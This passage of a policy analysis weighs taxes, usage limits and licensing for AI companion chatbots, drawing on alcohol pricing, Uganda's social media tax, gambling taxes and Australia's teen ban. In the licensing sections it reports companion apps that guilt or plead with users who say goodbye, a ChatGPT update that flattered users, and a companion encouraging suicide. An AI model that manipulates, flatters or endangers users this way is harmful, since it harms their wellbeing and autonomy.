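Holmes and colleagues think dependent drinkers probably cut back, because deaths from alcohol dependence and liver disease fell quickly, which could happen only if people who were already ill drank less. Wyper and colleagues estimated a 23 percent fall in deaths from dependence, although hospital admissions for it rose by 7 percent. The interviews also missed anyone who cut down enough not to need treatment. Probably some dependent drinkers drank less, while others paid more and went without other things. Clare Beeston,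 who led the official evaluation, said that a minimum price alone was not enough for people with dependence, according to Drink and Drugs News' *MUP cut alcohol deaths by 13 per cent, claims final report*.

Inflation had eroded most of the 50p minimum's effect by September 2024, when the Scottish government raised it to 65p. Holmes and colleagues' model predicts that the new level will reduce drinking by 12 percent and the number of harmful drinkers by 29 percent, compared with a 50p minimum that kept pace with inflation. Alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland fell by 3 percent in 2025, to 1,152, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%* (2026). England's rose to 7,776, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). The contrast is encouraging, but one year's totals can't show that the higher price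 was responsible.

A minimum price for chatbots would not target heavy users the way a minimum price for alcohol targets heavy drinkers, who buy cheap alcohol. Heavy chatbot users are probably more likely than light users to pay for a subscription already, so a minimum monthly price would mostly affect light users of free versions.

### Uganda's daily tax on social media

Uganda began taxing social media users directly on 1 July 2018. They had to pay 200 shillings, about 5 US cents, for each day they used any of more than 50 apps, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. Phone companies collected the money through mobile payments. *Taxing dissent* (Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) calculates that a year's payments came to about 1 percent of the country's income per person, a share that would be $1.60 a day in the United States.

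They measured the effect on Twitter by comparing Uganda with a synthetic control. This was a weighted mix of other African countries, mainly Rwanda, Kenya and Ghana, that had closely matched Uganda's Twitter use before the tax. The number of Ugandans tweeting fell by 13 percent relative to the control and stayed lower, and the number of new accounts fell by 20 percent. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had introduced the tax, and few showed changes as large.

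The tax discouraged light users most. The number of people who tweeted less than once a day fell by 18 percent, which fits the theory that a flat fee drives out light users while the heaviest ones stay. The number of users without an Apple device, a rough sign of lower income, fell by 17 percent.

Estimates for internet use as a whole are larger but less reliable, because they are before-and-after counts with no comparison country. Global Voices' *Uganda's social media tax is leaving people disconnected* (2019) reports that the share of Ugandans using the internet fell from 47.4 to 35 percent within three months. After a year and a half, the number of users was down by at least 30 percent, or about 3 million people, according to a Deutsche Welle figure in Global Voices' *Taxing dissent* (2019). The Twitter study, however, covers only people who shared their location, who may be better off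 than most internet users and so less affected by the tax.

Many Ugandans avoided the tax with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide which apps a phone is using. Godfrey Mutabazi, the head of the communications regulator, warned that the extra data a VPN uses would cost them more than the tax (*Taxing dissent*, The Seattle Star, 2019). Some VPN users could still have appeared in the Twitter data, so more than 13 percent might have left if everyone had been forced to pay.

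The finance ministry said it wanted the tax to raise revenue, and expected 486 billion shillings (about $129 million) a year by 2022–23, according to OONI's *Uganda's Social Media Tax through the lens of network measurements*. President Yoweri Museveni also said he wanted to reduce online "gossip". Critics saw the tax as an attempt to silence opponents before the 2021 election. The government had blocked social media on election day in 2016, and the opposition politician Bobi Wine relied on social media to reach young voters.

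If the aim was to quiet dissent, the tax seems to have failed. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld estimate that tweets mentioning protests and similar action rose by 31 percent and protests and riots by 47 percent, though they acknowledge that other political events could explain part of the increase. The tax gave people something to protest about, and activists may have been among the users most willing to pay it.

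The tax brought in less than planned, and in July 2021 the government replaced it with a 12 percent duty on internet data. The duty is easier to collect but is a poor tax on engagement. Text uses very little data compared with video, so an evening with a text-based companion would cost almost nothing extra.

### How AI use responds to price

Most studies of AI prices concern developers who buy tokens. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from Microsoft and from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They estimated a short-run elasticity just above one, so a 10 percent price increase would reduce use by a little over 10 percent.

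OpenRouter's data can also make price seem less important than it is. *State of AI* (2026) reports that a model with a 10 percent lower price gets only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This figure hides much of the effect of price because it compares different models, and the better ones usually cost more and attract more customers. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their makers can run, handled 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. Customers who chose the closed models may care about price but care more about quality.

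Price may also affect how many tokens each request uses, the closest equivalent here to conversation length. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates elasticities from −0.12 to +0.19, depending on the method. A negative figure means that higher prices go with shorter requests, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

We can learn little from these estimates about people who chat for company. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that OpenRouter has no data on people who use apps such as ChatGPT directly. Developers also pay for each token, while companion users pay nothing or a flat monthly fee. The estimates are useful mainly for predicting how a token tax would affect businesses.

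There appears to be no public study of how people respond when a chatbot cuts its free allowance or puts a feature behind a paywall. Only about one in ten ChatGPT users pays. The extra allowance and features of a paid plan aren't worth the price to the rest, but they might not leave if free service ended. OpenAI could measure their response by giving random groups of users different daily limits and recording how many left, subscribed or switched to another chatbot.

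### Starting from a price of zero

Price elasticities can't be calculated for free products, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Economists instead need to know how much use falls for each cent charged. The best estimate for social media comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which paying people $2.50 an hour to use it less reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If people respond in proportion, each $1 an hour would reduce use by about 22 minutes a day.

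Most proposed taxes are far smaller than that. Even if Kuaishou charged users the full 0.8 cents an hour that a 10 percent advertising tax would cost it, they would watch about 11 seconds less a day by the same calculation. Nearly all the effect of such a tax would have to come from changes to the product.

This arithmetic may understate the effect of charging anything at all, because people who have never paid must enter card details and decide whether the app is worth it. Uganda's tax was a charge on something that had been free, but it was also large for the people paying it. The American equivalent is $1.60 a day, or about $48 a month, nearly a hundred times the top Illinois fee of 50 cents. The 13 percent fall in Twitter users is therefore weak evidence about small fees, but it does suggest that a product can keep most of its users despite a large flat fee.

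### What people would use instead

Soda taxes work partly because water is a good substitute. The review of dietary policies reports that purchases of bottled water rose by 58 percent in the first two months of Philadelphia's tax. Someone who gives up a companion app could turn to a friend, but they could also turn to a social media feed or a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

A tax that covered only the largest apps might reduce their use without reducing chatbot use overall, because other chatbots are easy to find. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90 percent less than closed models of comparable ability, so a small company can build a companion chatbot cheaply.

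Switching products can create new risks. After Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol, some dependent drinkers told interviewers that they had moved from cider to vodka, and some families worried that the drinkers were getting drunk faster. Wyper and colleagues estimated that deaths from sudden causes such as alcohol poisoning rose by 7 percent, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. They suggested that drinkers may have been eating less or choosing stronger drinks. Deaths from long-term drinking fell by much more, so the policy still saved lives overall.

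### Useful hours and harmful conversations

Cutting out a cigarette is good for nearly every smoker, but the same is not true of cutting time on social media or with a chatbot. Uganda's tax also covered WhatsApp, which many people use to talk to their families and run small businesses. OONI cites an estimate that Uganda's new taxes would raise the cost of internet access by 30 percent for the poorest people. A tax on general assistants could similarly discourage harmless conversations, unless it applied only above a certain number of hours.

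The amount of use may also be a poor measure of chatbot harm. A unit of alcohol has much the same effect whichever company sells it, so a price per unit can work across thousands of drinks. But the effect of an hour with a chatbot depends on its replies, as the British trial found with warmer models. Fang and colleagues caution that their results apply to ChatGPT's interface and safety rules, and call for research on products with different safeguards.

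A single conversation may be enough to cause some of the worst harms. If an app responds badly to a user who is thinking about suicide, the danger doesn't depend on how long that person spent chatting the week before. If a flat fee drove away 13 percent of a companion app's users, the share that Uganda's tax drove from Twitter, the number of these conversations would probably fall by less than 13 percent, because the most attached users would be the least likely to leave. A safety rule for handling such conversations would also protect the users who stayed.

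## How firms and users escape a tax

After a tax, part of the fall in sales may come from people switching to sellers who don't charge it. Companies can also keep their users but arrange for fewer of them, or less income, to be taxed. Taxes on soda, cigarettes and online gambling have all been avoided in these ways, some much more than others.

### Buying across a border

The 38 percent fall in soda sales at Philadelphia's chain stores already allows for people who shopped outside the city. Sales inside the city fell by 51 percent, but higher sales just over the boundary offset about a quarter of that drop. The economists Stephan Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao estimated a larger offset. They found that sales in the city fell by 46 percent, but by only 22 percent after counting extra purchases elsewhere. People bought less soda on either estimate, but a city that looked only at its own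 shops would greatly overestimate the tax's effect.

At 1.5 cents an ounce, the tax on a pack of twelve 12-ounce cans is $2.16, so a family that bought five packs outside the city saved almost $11, which could make the drive worthwhile.

Users can switch chatbots just by downloading a different app, but the new companion won't remember anything they told the old one, which gives long-time users one more reason to stay.

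### Illicit cigarettes

Cigarette companies often warn that higher taxes will drive smokers to smugglers, and they pay for many of the estimates that support the warning. In a 2019 review in *Tobacco Control*, Gallagher and colleagues examined 35 assessments of industry-funded estimates. Most found that the industry's figures were higher than independent ones, and many criticised the industry's data collection.

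Independent estimates are uncertain too. In 2015, a panel of the US National Academies estimated that illicit sales made up between 8.5 and 21 percent of the American cigarette market. Much of this trade is smuggling from low-tax states to high-tax ones. Even at the high estimate, about four-fifths of sales were legal, so smuggling reduced the effect of the taxes without cancelling it.

### The Dutch gambling tax

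The Netherlands taxes most gambling on what operators keep after paying out prizes. It raised the rate from 30.5 to 34.2 percent in January 2025 and to 37.8 percent a year later. A review by the gambling regulator and the finance ministry found that the extra revenue fell far short of the target (Kansspelautoriteit and Ministerie van Financiën, *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting*, 2026).

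| Change from 2024, € million | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Government's target | +108 | +216 |
| Actual change in revenue | +2 | +57 |
| Change after adjusting for other events | +83 | +138 |
| Part due to the higher rate | +116 | +228 |
| Part due to a smaller taxable base | −33 | −90 |

The adjustment matters because the government had also tightened its rules on online gambling in October 2024. Players over 23 had to show that they could afford it before paying in more than €700 a month, net of withdrawals, and the limit for younger adults was €300. The 2024 European football championship had also raised that year's betting income. After adjusting for both events, the base still shrank enough to remove 28 percent of the expected gain in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The review can't separate the tax's effect from that of the regulator's stricter enforcement of the new rules.

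The state gained even less than the adjusted figures suggest, because it owns Holland Casino and most of Nederlandse Loterij, the national lottery company. The review estimates that the higher tax reduced the two companies' profits and contributions by about €43 million in 2025 and €88 million in 2026. Most of that money could have gone to the government.

VNLOK, a trade body for online operators, estimated that the sector's tax payments fell by 13 percent in 2025, according to Lottery Daily's *Nederlandse Loterij hands €5m check to KNVB amateur football* (2026), though the figures it gives, €322 million and €288 million, imply a fall of 11 percent. Both percentages are compatible with the official figure, which also covers lotteries, casinos and arcades. In its *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the regulator says that licensed online gambling shrank by 18.5 percent that year and attributes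 this to both the deposit limits and the tax. The later review found that most of the drop came straight after the limits, and found no sign of a strong effect from the tax.

### Where the gamblers went

According to the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), 91 to 95 percent of online gamblers in the Netherlands use licensed sites, depending on how one counts people who also use illegal ones. But licensed sites take about 53 percent of the money. Both shares were already falling before the gambling tax rose, so the report doesn't attribute the fall to the tax.

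The gap between the two shares suggests that the heaviest gamblers use illegal sites. Licensed sites take about €100 million a month from 500,000 players, or €200 each. The regulator estimates that only about 50,000 people use illegal sites. If the 53 percent is right, those sites take nearly €90 million a month, or almost €1,800 from each user.

The calculation rests on weak data. The player count comes from software that tracks the devices of a panel with only about 300 online gamblers, and the money estimate comes from Google search volumes. The regulator left out three illegal operators because it suspected someone had inflated their search numbers. Still, a government that taxed AI companions could face the same problem, keeping nearly all users inside the system but losing many of the hours it cared about most.

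The number of accounts on licensed gambling sites rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million between the two halves of 2025, while the number of monthly players fell from about 540,000 to 500,000. Players used an average of 3.2 sites each, up from 2.8 a year earlier. The regulator suspects that some of them opened extra accounts to get round the deposit limits, which apply to each account separately. If a charge on chatbot hours started above a threshold, users could avoid it in a similar way by splitting their hours across accounts.

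### What Britain expects

In April 2026, Britain raised its duty on online casino games from 21 to 40 percent. A new 25 percent rate on most online betting follows in April 2027. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's official forecaster, expected the whole package to raise £1.8 billion in 2029–30 if nobody changed their behaviour, and £1.1 billion after allowing for the changes it expected (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2025).

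The forecaster assumed that operators would pass on about 90 percent of the increase through worse odds or smaller payouts, and that players would then gamble less. It expects this to reduce tax revenue by £0.5 billion, including losses from players who move to illegal sites, though it doesn't say how many would. It expects revenue to fall by another £0.1 billion as operators shift their business towards games with lower tax rates.

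H2 Gambling Capital (2025), a company that sells gambling data, was more pessimistic. It predicted that the government would keep only about £800 million of a possible £1.6 billion, that the illegal market would double in size, and that licensed operators' share of online casino spending would fall to 80 percent. The government accepts in its note on the *Gambling duty changes* that some players may turn to illegal sites, and it has promised the regulator an extra £26 million over three years to deal with those sites.

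Forecasts like these depend heavily on their assumptions. IPPR's *Analysis of industry claims about the effects of higher gambling taxes* checked an Ernst & Young scenario in which operators pass on all of a rise in duty from 15 to 25 percent. In the calculation by IPPR, a think tank that had proposed the rise, operators increase their take from 6 to 10 percent of stakes, and stakes fall by 23 percent. Operators then keep 5.8 percent of the original stakes after tax, up from 5.1 percent before the rise. If cutting payouts were that profitable, they would presumably have done it already. Real operators would probably absorb more of the tax, which would give players less reason to leave.

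### Foreign apps, VPNs and companions at home

Britain used to tax online gambling according to where the operator was based, which rewarded companies for moving offshore. It now charges duty on profits from British customers wherever the company is based, as the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Betting and gaming duties* explains. Chicago and Illinois already count local users regardless of where the company is based, so Character.AI or MiniMax would not avoid this kind of tax by moving its headquarters.

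A foreign company with no local office could ignore the tax. The government would then have to enforce it through businesses it can reach. Apple and Google already collect sales taxes on many app purchases, so they could also collect a companion tax and remove apps that don't register. Apps that run in a web browser would be harder to reach, though most of them still need a card company to take payments.

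A VPN helps users only if they notice the tax, as Ugandans did when they had to pay to open an app. If the company pays the tax and treats all its users alike, nobody gains by pretending to be in another state. The Illinois ban on charging users differently by location could therefore also reduce avoidance, because it removes the main reason to hide one's location.

None of these measures would reach companions that people run on their own computers using open-weight models, because no company records the hours or receives any money. Setting one up takes a fairly powerful computer and some patience, which will put off most people, but perhaps not those who already spend hours a night with a companion. Those who switched would lose any safeguards the company had built in.

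### How Australian teenagers got round a ban

Since December 2025, ten social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. This access rule depends on companies knowing who their users are, as would a higher tax rate for minors or a charge that starts above a certain number of hours.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the ban and reached 408 again about three months after it began. In the second survey, 86 percent of those aged 12–13 and 89 percent of those aged 14–15 had used a restricted platform in the past week, down from 95 and 98 percent. These small falls may not be real, because the percentages are shares of the original sample, including those who didn't answer the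 second survey. Among those who did, the share seems to have been above 90 percent in both groups.

Most didn't need a trick. The table shows how the under-16s who still used the platforms got in. Some used more than one method.

| Method | Aged 12–13 | Aged 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account | 54% | 68% |
| Someone else's account | 29% | 9% |
| A fake account | 15% | 19% |
| A private browser window | 11% | 6% |
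| A VPN or proxy server | 3% | 2% |

Platforms had asked only 24 percent of the younger group and 39 percent of the older one for their age, and fewer still for a selfie. The regulator's own evaluation, eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), has similar findings. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* reports that half the children who kept an account attributed this to the platform. Platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to The Star's *'A minute to get around it'* (2026), but teenage use fell only from 86 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of use.

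The study is much weaker on whether the ban had any effect. Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, because daily use should jump at the age limit if the ban works. They found a gap of about 5 percentage points, but only 87 teenagers were close enough in age to count, and the uncertainty range, from −92 to +83 points, is consistent with almost any effect. Daily use did fall from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose among those over 16.

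The ban doesn't seem to have sent teenagers to AI companions. Depending on age group, 23 to 40 percent said they were spending less time with them, while 8 to 12 percent said they were spending more. Many reported using messaging apps more.

Better age checks might produce a different result. Barnes and colleagues mention that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began, although VPN subscriptions surged. Australia's government has promised tougher penalties, according to Kukolja's *Study finds Australia's social media ban for children has barely affected access*. Britain plans a minimum age of 18 for romantic AI chatbots, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*. That rule will fail in the same way if the apps only ask people how old they are.

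### Relabelling and bundling

Britain expects to lose £0.1 billion as operators rearrange their games, because similar products face very different tax rates. An AI company could rearrange its products more easily, since one model can act as a friend, a tutor or a game character depending on its instructions. If companion apps faced a special tax, a company might call its app a wellness aid or a game.

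An auditor could compare the tax return with the app's advertising, its app store category and how people use it. If most sessions in an app labelled as a study aid take place after midnight with a character called "Your boyfriend", the label is wrong. The auditor could also test how the app responds when a user says goodbye. An audit can't settle how to tax general assistants, because a company hasn't mislabelled anything if only a few of its users treat the assistant as a companion.

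A company can hide taxable income by bundling a taxed product with an untaxed one. Suppose it sells an AI companion for $10 a month and an untaxed video generator for $30, then offers both for $20. If it splits the price in proportion, $5 belongs to the companion, and a 10 percent tax takes 50 cents. If it attributes only $1 to the companion, the tax is 10 cents. Accounting standards already require companies to divide a bundle's price according to the separate prices, so the auditor would check the split against those. If the company stopped selling the companion separately, that evidence would be gone, and the law should then set a default share of the bundle's price.

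### Splitting and under-counting

A tax with a threshold or rising rates gives firms a reason to split into smaller units. Under the Illinois fee, a platform with 5 million local users owes $2,165,000 a month. Ten apps with 500,000 users each would owe $40,000 apiece, or $400,000 together, if the state treated them as separate platforms. An AI companion company could split easily by giving each popular character its own app. A common owner, shared servers and a single login would be signs of such a split. The simple remedy is to combine all of an owner's products before applying the threshold, as Britain's digital services tax does.

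Under-counting users is riskier for a company that sells advertising, because it wants advertisers to believe that its audience is large. Suppose a company reports 900,000 Illinois users of its feed to the state and 1.5 million to advertisers. The monthly fee would be $140,000 on the first figure and $415,000 on the second. Some difference is legitimate, since one person may hold several accounts, but the company would have to explain the rest. A subscription app has no advertisers to report to, but its payment records give a minimum number of users.

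Minutes are easier to underreport. A company could stop the clock after ten seconds without a tap, so that reading a long reply barely counts. An auditor could use test phones for a known length of time and compare that with what the company records. The Dutch gambling regulator has two other tools that would suit AI. Licensed gambling sites must store pseudonymised records of play in a data vault that the regulator can use, and the regulator buys data from a panel of people whose devices record which sites they visit. Chatbot records would be more sensitive, but a vault would need only the times of sessions, not the conversations.

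### Fighting the tax

An industry can also try to get a tax repealed, as American soda companies have often done. In 2010 their trade association spent about $16 million on a ballot measure in Washington State that repealed a new soda tax within months. Cook County, which includes Chicago, began taxing sweetened drinks in August 2017, and its board voted to end the tax that October after a heavy campaign by the industry and retailers. In California, the industry paid for a 2018 ballot measure that would have made it harder for local governments to raise any tax. It withdrew the measure when the legislature agreed to ban new local soda taxes until 2031.

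Industry spending doesn't always defeat a tax. The beverage industry spent more than $2 million opposing Berkeley's soda tax in 2014, but about three-quarters of voters backed it. Still, losing in one city does the industry little harm if it can persuade the state to stop other cities from passing similar taxes.

The same calculation would give the large feed platforms a reason to campaign. If a $20 million campaign had a one-in-five chance of ending the $200 million Illinois fee, it would save them an expected $40 million in the first year alone. The platforms have also gone to court. Companion-app makers have much less money and would gain much less from such a campaign.

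A company can also withdraw the service. In December 2014, Google closed Google News in Spain because a new law would have required it to pay publishers for showing extracts of their articles. Google reopened it in 2022, after Spain allowed publishers to negotiate their own terms. Google gave up little by closing the service, which carried no advertisements in Spain. Free chatbots are in a similar position when they cost more to run than they earn. A fee at the top Illinois rate, $6 a year per user, might persuade OpenAI to end free access in one state. A company whose feed earns several times the fee from each user would probably keep offering it.

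### What matters most for AI

Relabelling is probably the most serious problem for a tax on companion apps. If the tax covers only those apps, every maker has a reason to present its product as something else, and can do so by changing the description and a few instructions. Makers would gain less from relabelling if a broad class of chatbots were taxed at a low rate, with a higher rate for apps that fail behaviour tests.

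Extra accounts are the main threat to an hourly charge on use above a threshold, the design that did best in the worked example. Dutch gamblers open extra accounts because they run into the limit themselves. If the company pays the charge and users see no limit, users have little reason to open more accounts, but the company gains whenever someone's hours are spread over several. The law could require companies to add up hours across accounts that share a device or payment card, which they can often detect already. Adding up hours across different companies probably isn't worth the loss of privacy at first.

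Foreign apps threaten a tax on companions more than one on feeds, because a small team can build a companion but can't easily copy a network of friends and creators. Collecting the tax through app stores would cover much of this market. Some people will always escape by using VPNs or running models at home, though few of the Australian teenagers used a VPN while easier routes were open. The government should still monitor home use, because a few thousand very heavy users could switch to it without visibly changing the total number of companion users.

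The greatest danger to a tax on feeds is repeal. Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks lost between a quarter and a half of its effect because people shopped outside the city, while Cook County's lost all of its effect when the county repealed it after four months.

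## How licensing would work, and what it has done elsewhere

Under a licence, a company can't offer its product unless it meets the regulator's conditions, whereas a company can pay a tax and carry on as before. A licensing regulator therefore has to know which conditions are worth imposing. Whether licensing works better than a tax depends partly on how harm builds up with use.

### When a limit does better than a tax

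A tax on hours sets the price of an hour, but the regulator can't be sure how many hours people will use. If it limits hours instead, the uncertainty is about how much people lose by stopping. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a tax or a limit leads to more harmful mistakes when the regulator can't predict how people will respond, and he had no general preference between them. With full information, the two can produce the same result, and a regulator needs the same facts to set either one correctly.

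Rewritten for hours of use, his formula is

advantage of a tax = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²),

where h is how fast the harm of an extra hour rises with use, v is how fast the value of an extra hour to the user falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that value. If harm rises faster than value falls, the result is negative and a limit is better.

Suppose an evening's chat is harmless for the first hour. After that, the harm per hour starts at zero and rises by $2 with each further hour. The regulator estimates that after two hours people will value more chat at $2 an hour, and that this value falls by $1 with each hour. The $2 estimate could be $1 too low, if users are keener than expected, or $1 too high. If it is right, a tax of $2 an hour and a limit of two hours work equally well. The table shows what happens if it is wrong, and what would happen if every hour did the same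 $2 of harm.

| Harm and users | Best hours | Hours under a $2 tax | Hours under a two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising harm, keen users | 2⅓ | 3 | 2 |
| Rising harm, less keen users | 1⅔ | 1 | 2 |
| Constant harm, keen users | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Constant harm, less keen users | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When harm rises, the tax leaves people an average of 67 cents an evening worse off than the ideal, and the limit leaves them 17 cents worse off. When harm is constant, the tax achieves the ideal, and the limit leaves people 50 cents worse off.

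Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount. So the shortage of evidence on chatbots is not in itself a reason to prefer licensing. Weitzman noted an exception in a footnote, and it may matter a great deal for AI companions. If attachment makes people both want to stay longer and suffer more from staying, a limit protects them better than a tax. Suppose each hour does $3 of harm to keen users and $1 to less keen users. The best amount is then two hours for both groups. The limit achieves exactly that, while the tax lets the keen users, who suffer most, stay for three hours.

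Weitzman also found that the case for a tax is stronger when many independent firms pollute the same air, since one firm's excess tends to offset another's restraint. That doesn't apply to chatbots, because one person going to bed early doesn't help someone else who is still chatting at three in the morning.

Nobody has measured how steeply chatbot harm rises with hours of use, so the formula can't settle the choice. Another of Weitzman's footnotes is more useful here. He pointed out that some things are hard to measure but easy to check, such as pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine, which is hard to record, and the mine's required equipment, which an inspector can easily see. Much of chatbot design is similar. A regulator can't easily measure the emotional pull of a companion chatbot, but it can check whether the app verifies ages.

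### Who would have to apply

The most developed proposal for AI companions is in Gaia Bernstein's *From Bans to Recalls* (2026). American law makes a drug company prove that a product is safe and effective before selling it, while a software company can usually launch without that proof. The main exception is software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Replika's makers sell it for companionship, not treatment, so the exception doesn't cover it. Bernstein would have regulators consider a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intention. She notes that regulators have widened the medical device category before. Until 2013 they supervised only software built into equipment such as x-ray machines, and then they added standalone software.

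A test based on effects is circular, because the regulator would have to know what a product does to people before deciding whether its maker must apply for a licence. A workable law would need a definition based on function, like the one in California's companion chatbot law. Bernstein counts ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI as having companion features, so general assistants would probably need a licence too. Licensing them is less troubling than taxing them, because a licence could cover only the companion functions, such as acting as a romantic partner, and not other uses of the same model, such as writing spreadsheets.

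Testing also helps regulators catch companies that relabel their products. A companion app sold as a study aid could still fail a test in which the regulator asks it to act as a girlfriend.

### What evidence of safety would mean

Under Bernstein's proposal, a company would have to show before launch that its product works within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. A company can test guardrails in days by having a language model play a user in distress, but finding out whether a companion displaces friends takes months of studying real people.

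Suppose the regulator wanted proof that a companion reduces time with friends by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with no companion. If the true effect were zero, a trial would need about 1,240 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing this. That is roughly 2,500 people, a little more than in the British trial of warm and cold models. Paying them $200 each would cost $500,000. MiniMax's consumer apps bring in that much in a little over two days, but a start-up may not have it.

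The law would have to say in advance which outcome decides approval, because that choice matters as much as the size of the trial. A regulator that looked only at emotional health would have approved the warmer models in the British trial, while one that looked at attachment might have refused them.

Most of the dispute over Bernstein's proposal is about whether a product should be allowed on the market when there is too little evidence to prove it harmful or safe. It would be allowed if the regulator had to prove harm, but not if the company had to prove safety. Bernstein treats the harms as documented, which goes further than the trials in adults support. Requiring proof of safety is easier to defend for children, because no trial has tested companions on them and they are poorly placed to judge the risk. For adults, it would deny people a product that many of them enjoy, on evidence that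 doesn't yet show much harm.

### Conditions of the licence

An age check is the obvious first requirement. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, legally required the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protect children. It found that none of the four had meaningful age checks. Bernstein would make age verification a design requirement, so a company without it would be in breach whether or not a particular child got in. That is sensible, since Australian teenagers got round the social media ban mostly because platforms never asked their age.

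Session breaks are easy to require and inspect. California's law requires companion apps to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Draft Chinese rules, described below, would require a reminder for all users after two hours of continuous use. Reminders at such long intervals will reach only people in extremely long sessions. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. Reminders that users can dismiss with one tap may also do little for the people they reach.

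A better-targeted licence condition could require an app not to guilt, plead with or tease users who say goodbye, and the regulator could test this with simulated users. According to Bernstein, Washington State already prohibits manipulative engagement features under an act of March 2026. A licence might allow these tactics in at most 1 percent of goodbyes, because language models make occasional mistakes. All five apps that used them in the Harvard tests would have exceeded that limit.

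Licensing conditions could also cover what happens to users' chat records when a company goes bankrupt. *Australia chatbot liability* (Called It, 2026) mentions that 42 state attorneys general in the United States want a bankruptcy court to stop an auction of Character.AI chats. A regulator could make every applicant commit to deleting such records, or to handing them only to their users, before anybody has a reason to sell them.

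### Monitoring and fees

Bernstein wants companies to report harm to users and changes in how people use the product, such as in the hours they spend with a companion. She argues that this would not burden companies much, because they already collect the data for advertising and training. She is right about hours, but companies' records contain much less information about harm. She also raises the possibility that organisations that use the technology, such as schools with AI tutors, should report what they see.

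Regulators shouldn't rely only on what companies tell them. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the Australian bill included schemes for giving data to researchers, as well as rules on "sock puppet identities", which are false accounts that let a tester see what a service does to an ordinary user. Such accounts would suit a goodbye test well.

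Licence fees could fund the system. A flat fee would be simple, but it would fall hardest on small companies, so most regulators scale fees with revenue. A fee could also act partly as a corrective tax. An app that pressured users to stay in 1 percent of goodbyes would meet the pass mark, but its maker could pay slightly more than the maker of an app that never did, and so would still have a reason to improve it.

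### Suspension and recall

Many companions are already on sale, so Bernstein regards recall as the most urgent tool. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary. A manufacturer finds a fault, reports it and fixes it, knowing that the regulator could force it to act. Software is easier to recall. Car companies now carry out some recalls by remote update, and a chatbot company could remove a harmful feature the same way.

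In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, which was in effect a voluntary recall. But OpenAI decided for itself that the fault was serious, and no outsider could have forced it to act.

Some AI companions will be harder to recall than a car. Replika's users grieved when it removed erotic role-play, and Bernstein notes the distress that follows a change in a companion's personality. She takes this as a reason to act early, before more people become attached. It is also a reason to prefer approval before launch to recall afterwards, and to give users notice when a recall isn't urgent. A companion that encourages suicide needs to be recalled immediately, but one that is merely too clingy could be changed over a few weeks.

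Bernstein goes further and argues that proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company can return to the market with a safer product. The comparison is a stretch, because a regulator that forces a recall normally has to identify a defect in a particular product. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill she cites, would keep minors away from all chatbots that simulate companionship, and it sets no test that such a chatbot could pass to be allowed back. A company could comply by no longer offering a companion, but that is what people usually mean by a ban. There may be good reasons to ban companions for children, but calling the ban a recall implies that somebody has examined each product.

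### Three governments' approaches

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently prohibit AI that humans can't control, pause the development of advanced AI until Congress sets federal safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate it. The full text had not yet been published when Axios reported on the bill in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill targets powerful AI, so it would probably not cover a companion app that ran on an older model. It could matter later, because an agency with authority over advanced AI would be well placed to license products.

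Australia has chosen a duty of care, under which companies need no permission in advance. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), in its September draft, required online services to provide a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Companies would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost and loss of privacy from preventing it, and could decline a precaution whose cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The draft was stricter about social media for under-16s. It treated endless feeds, personalised recommendations, counts of views or followers, and disappearing posts as harmful by definition, and services would have to switch them off.

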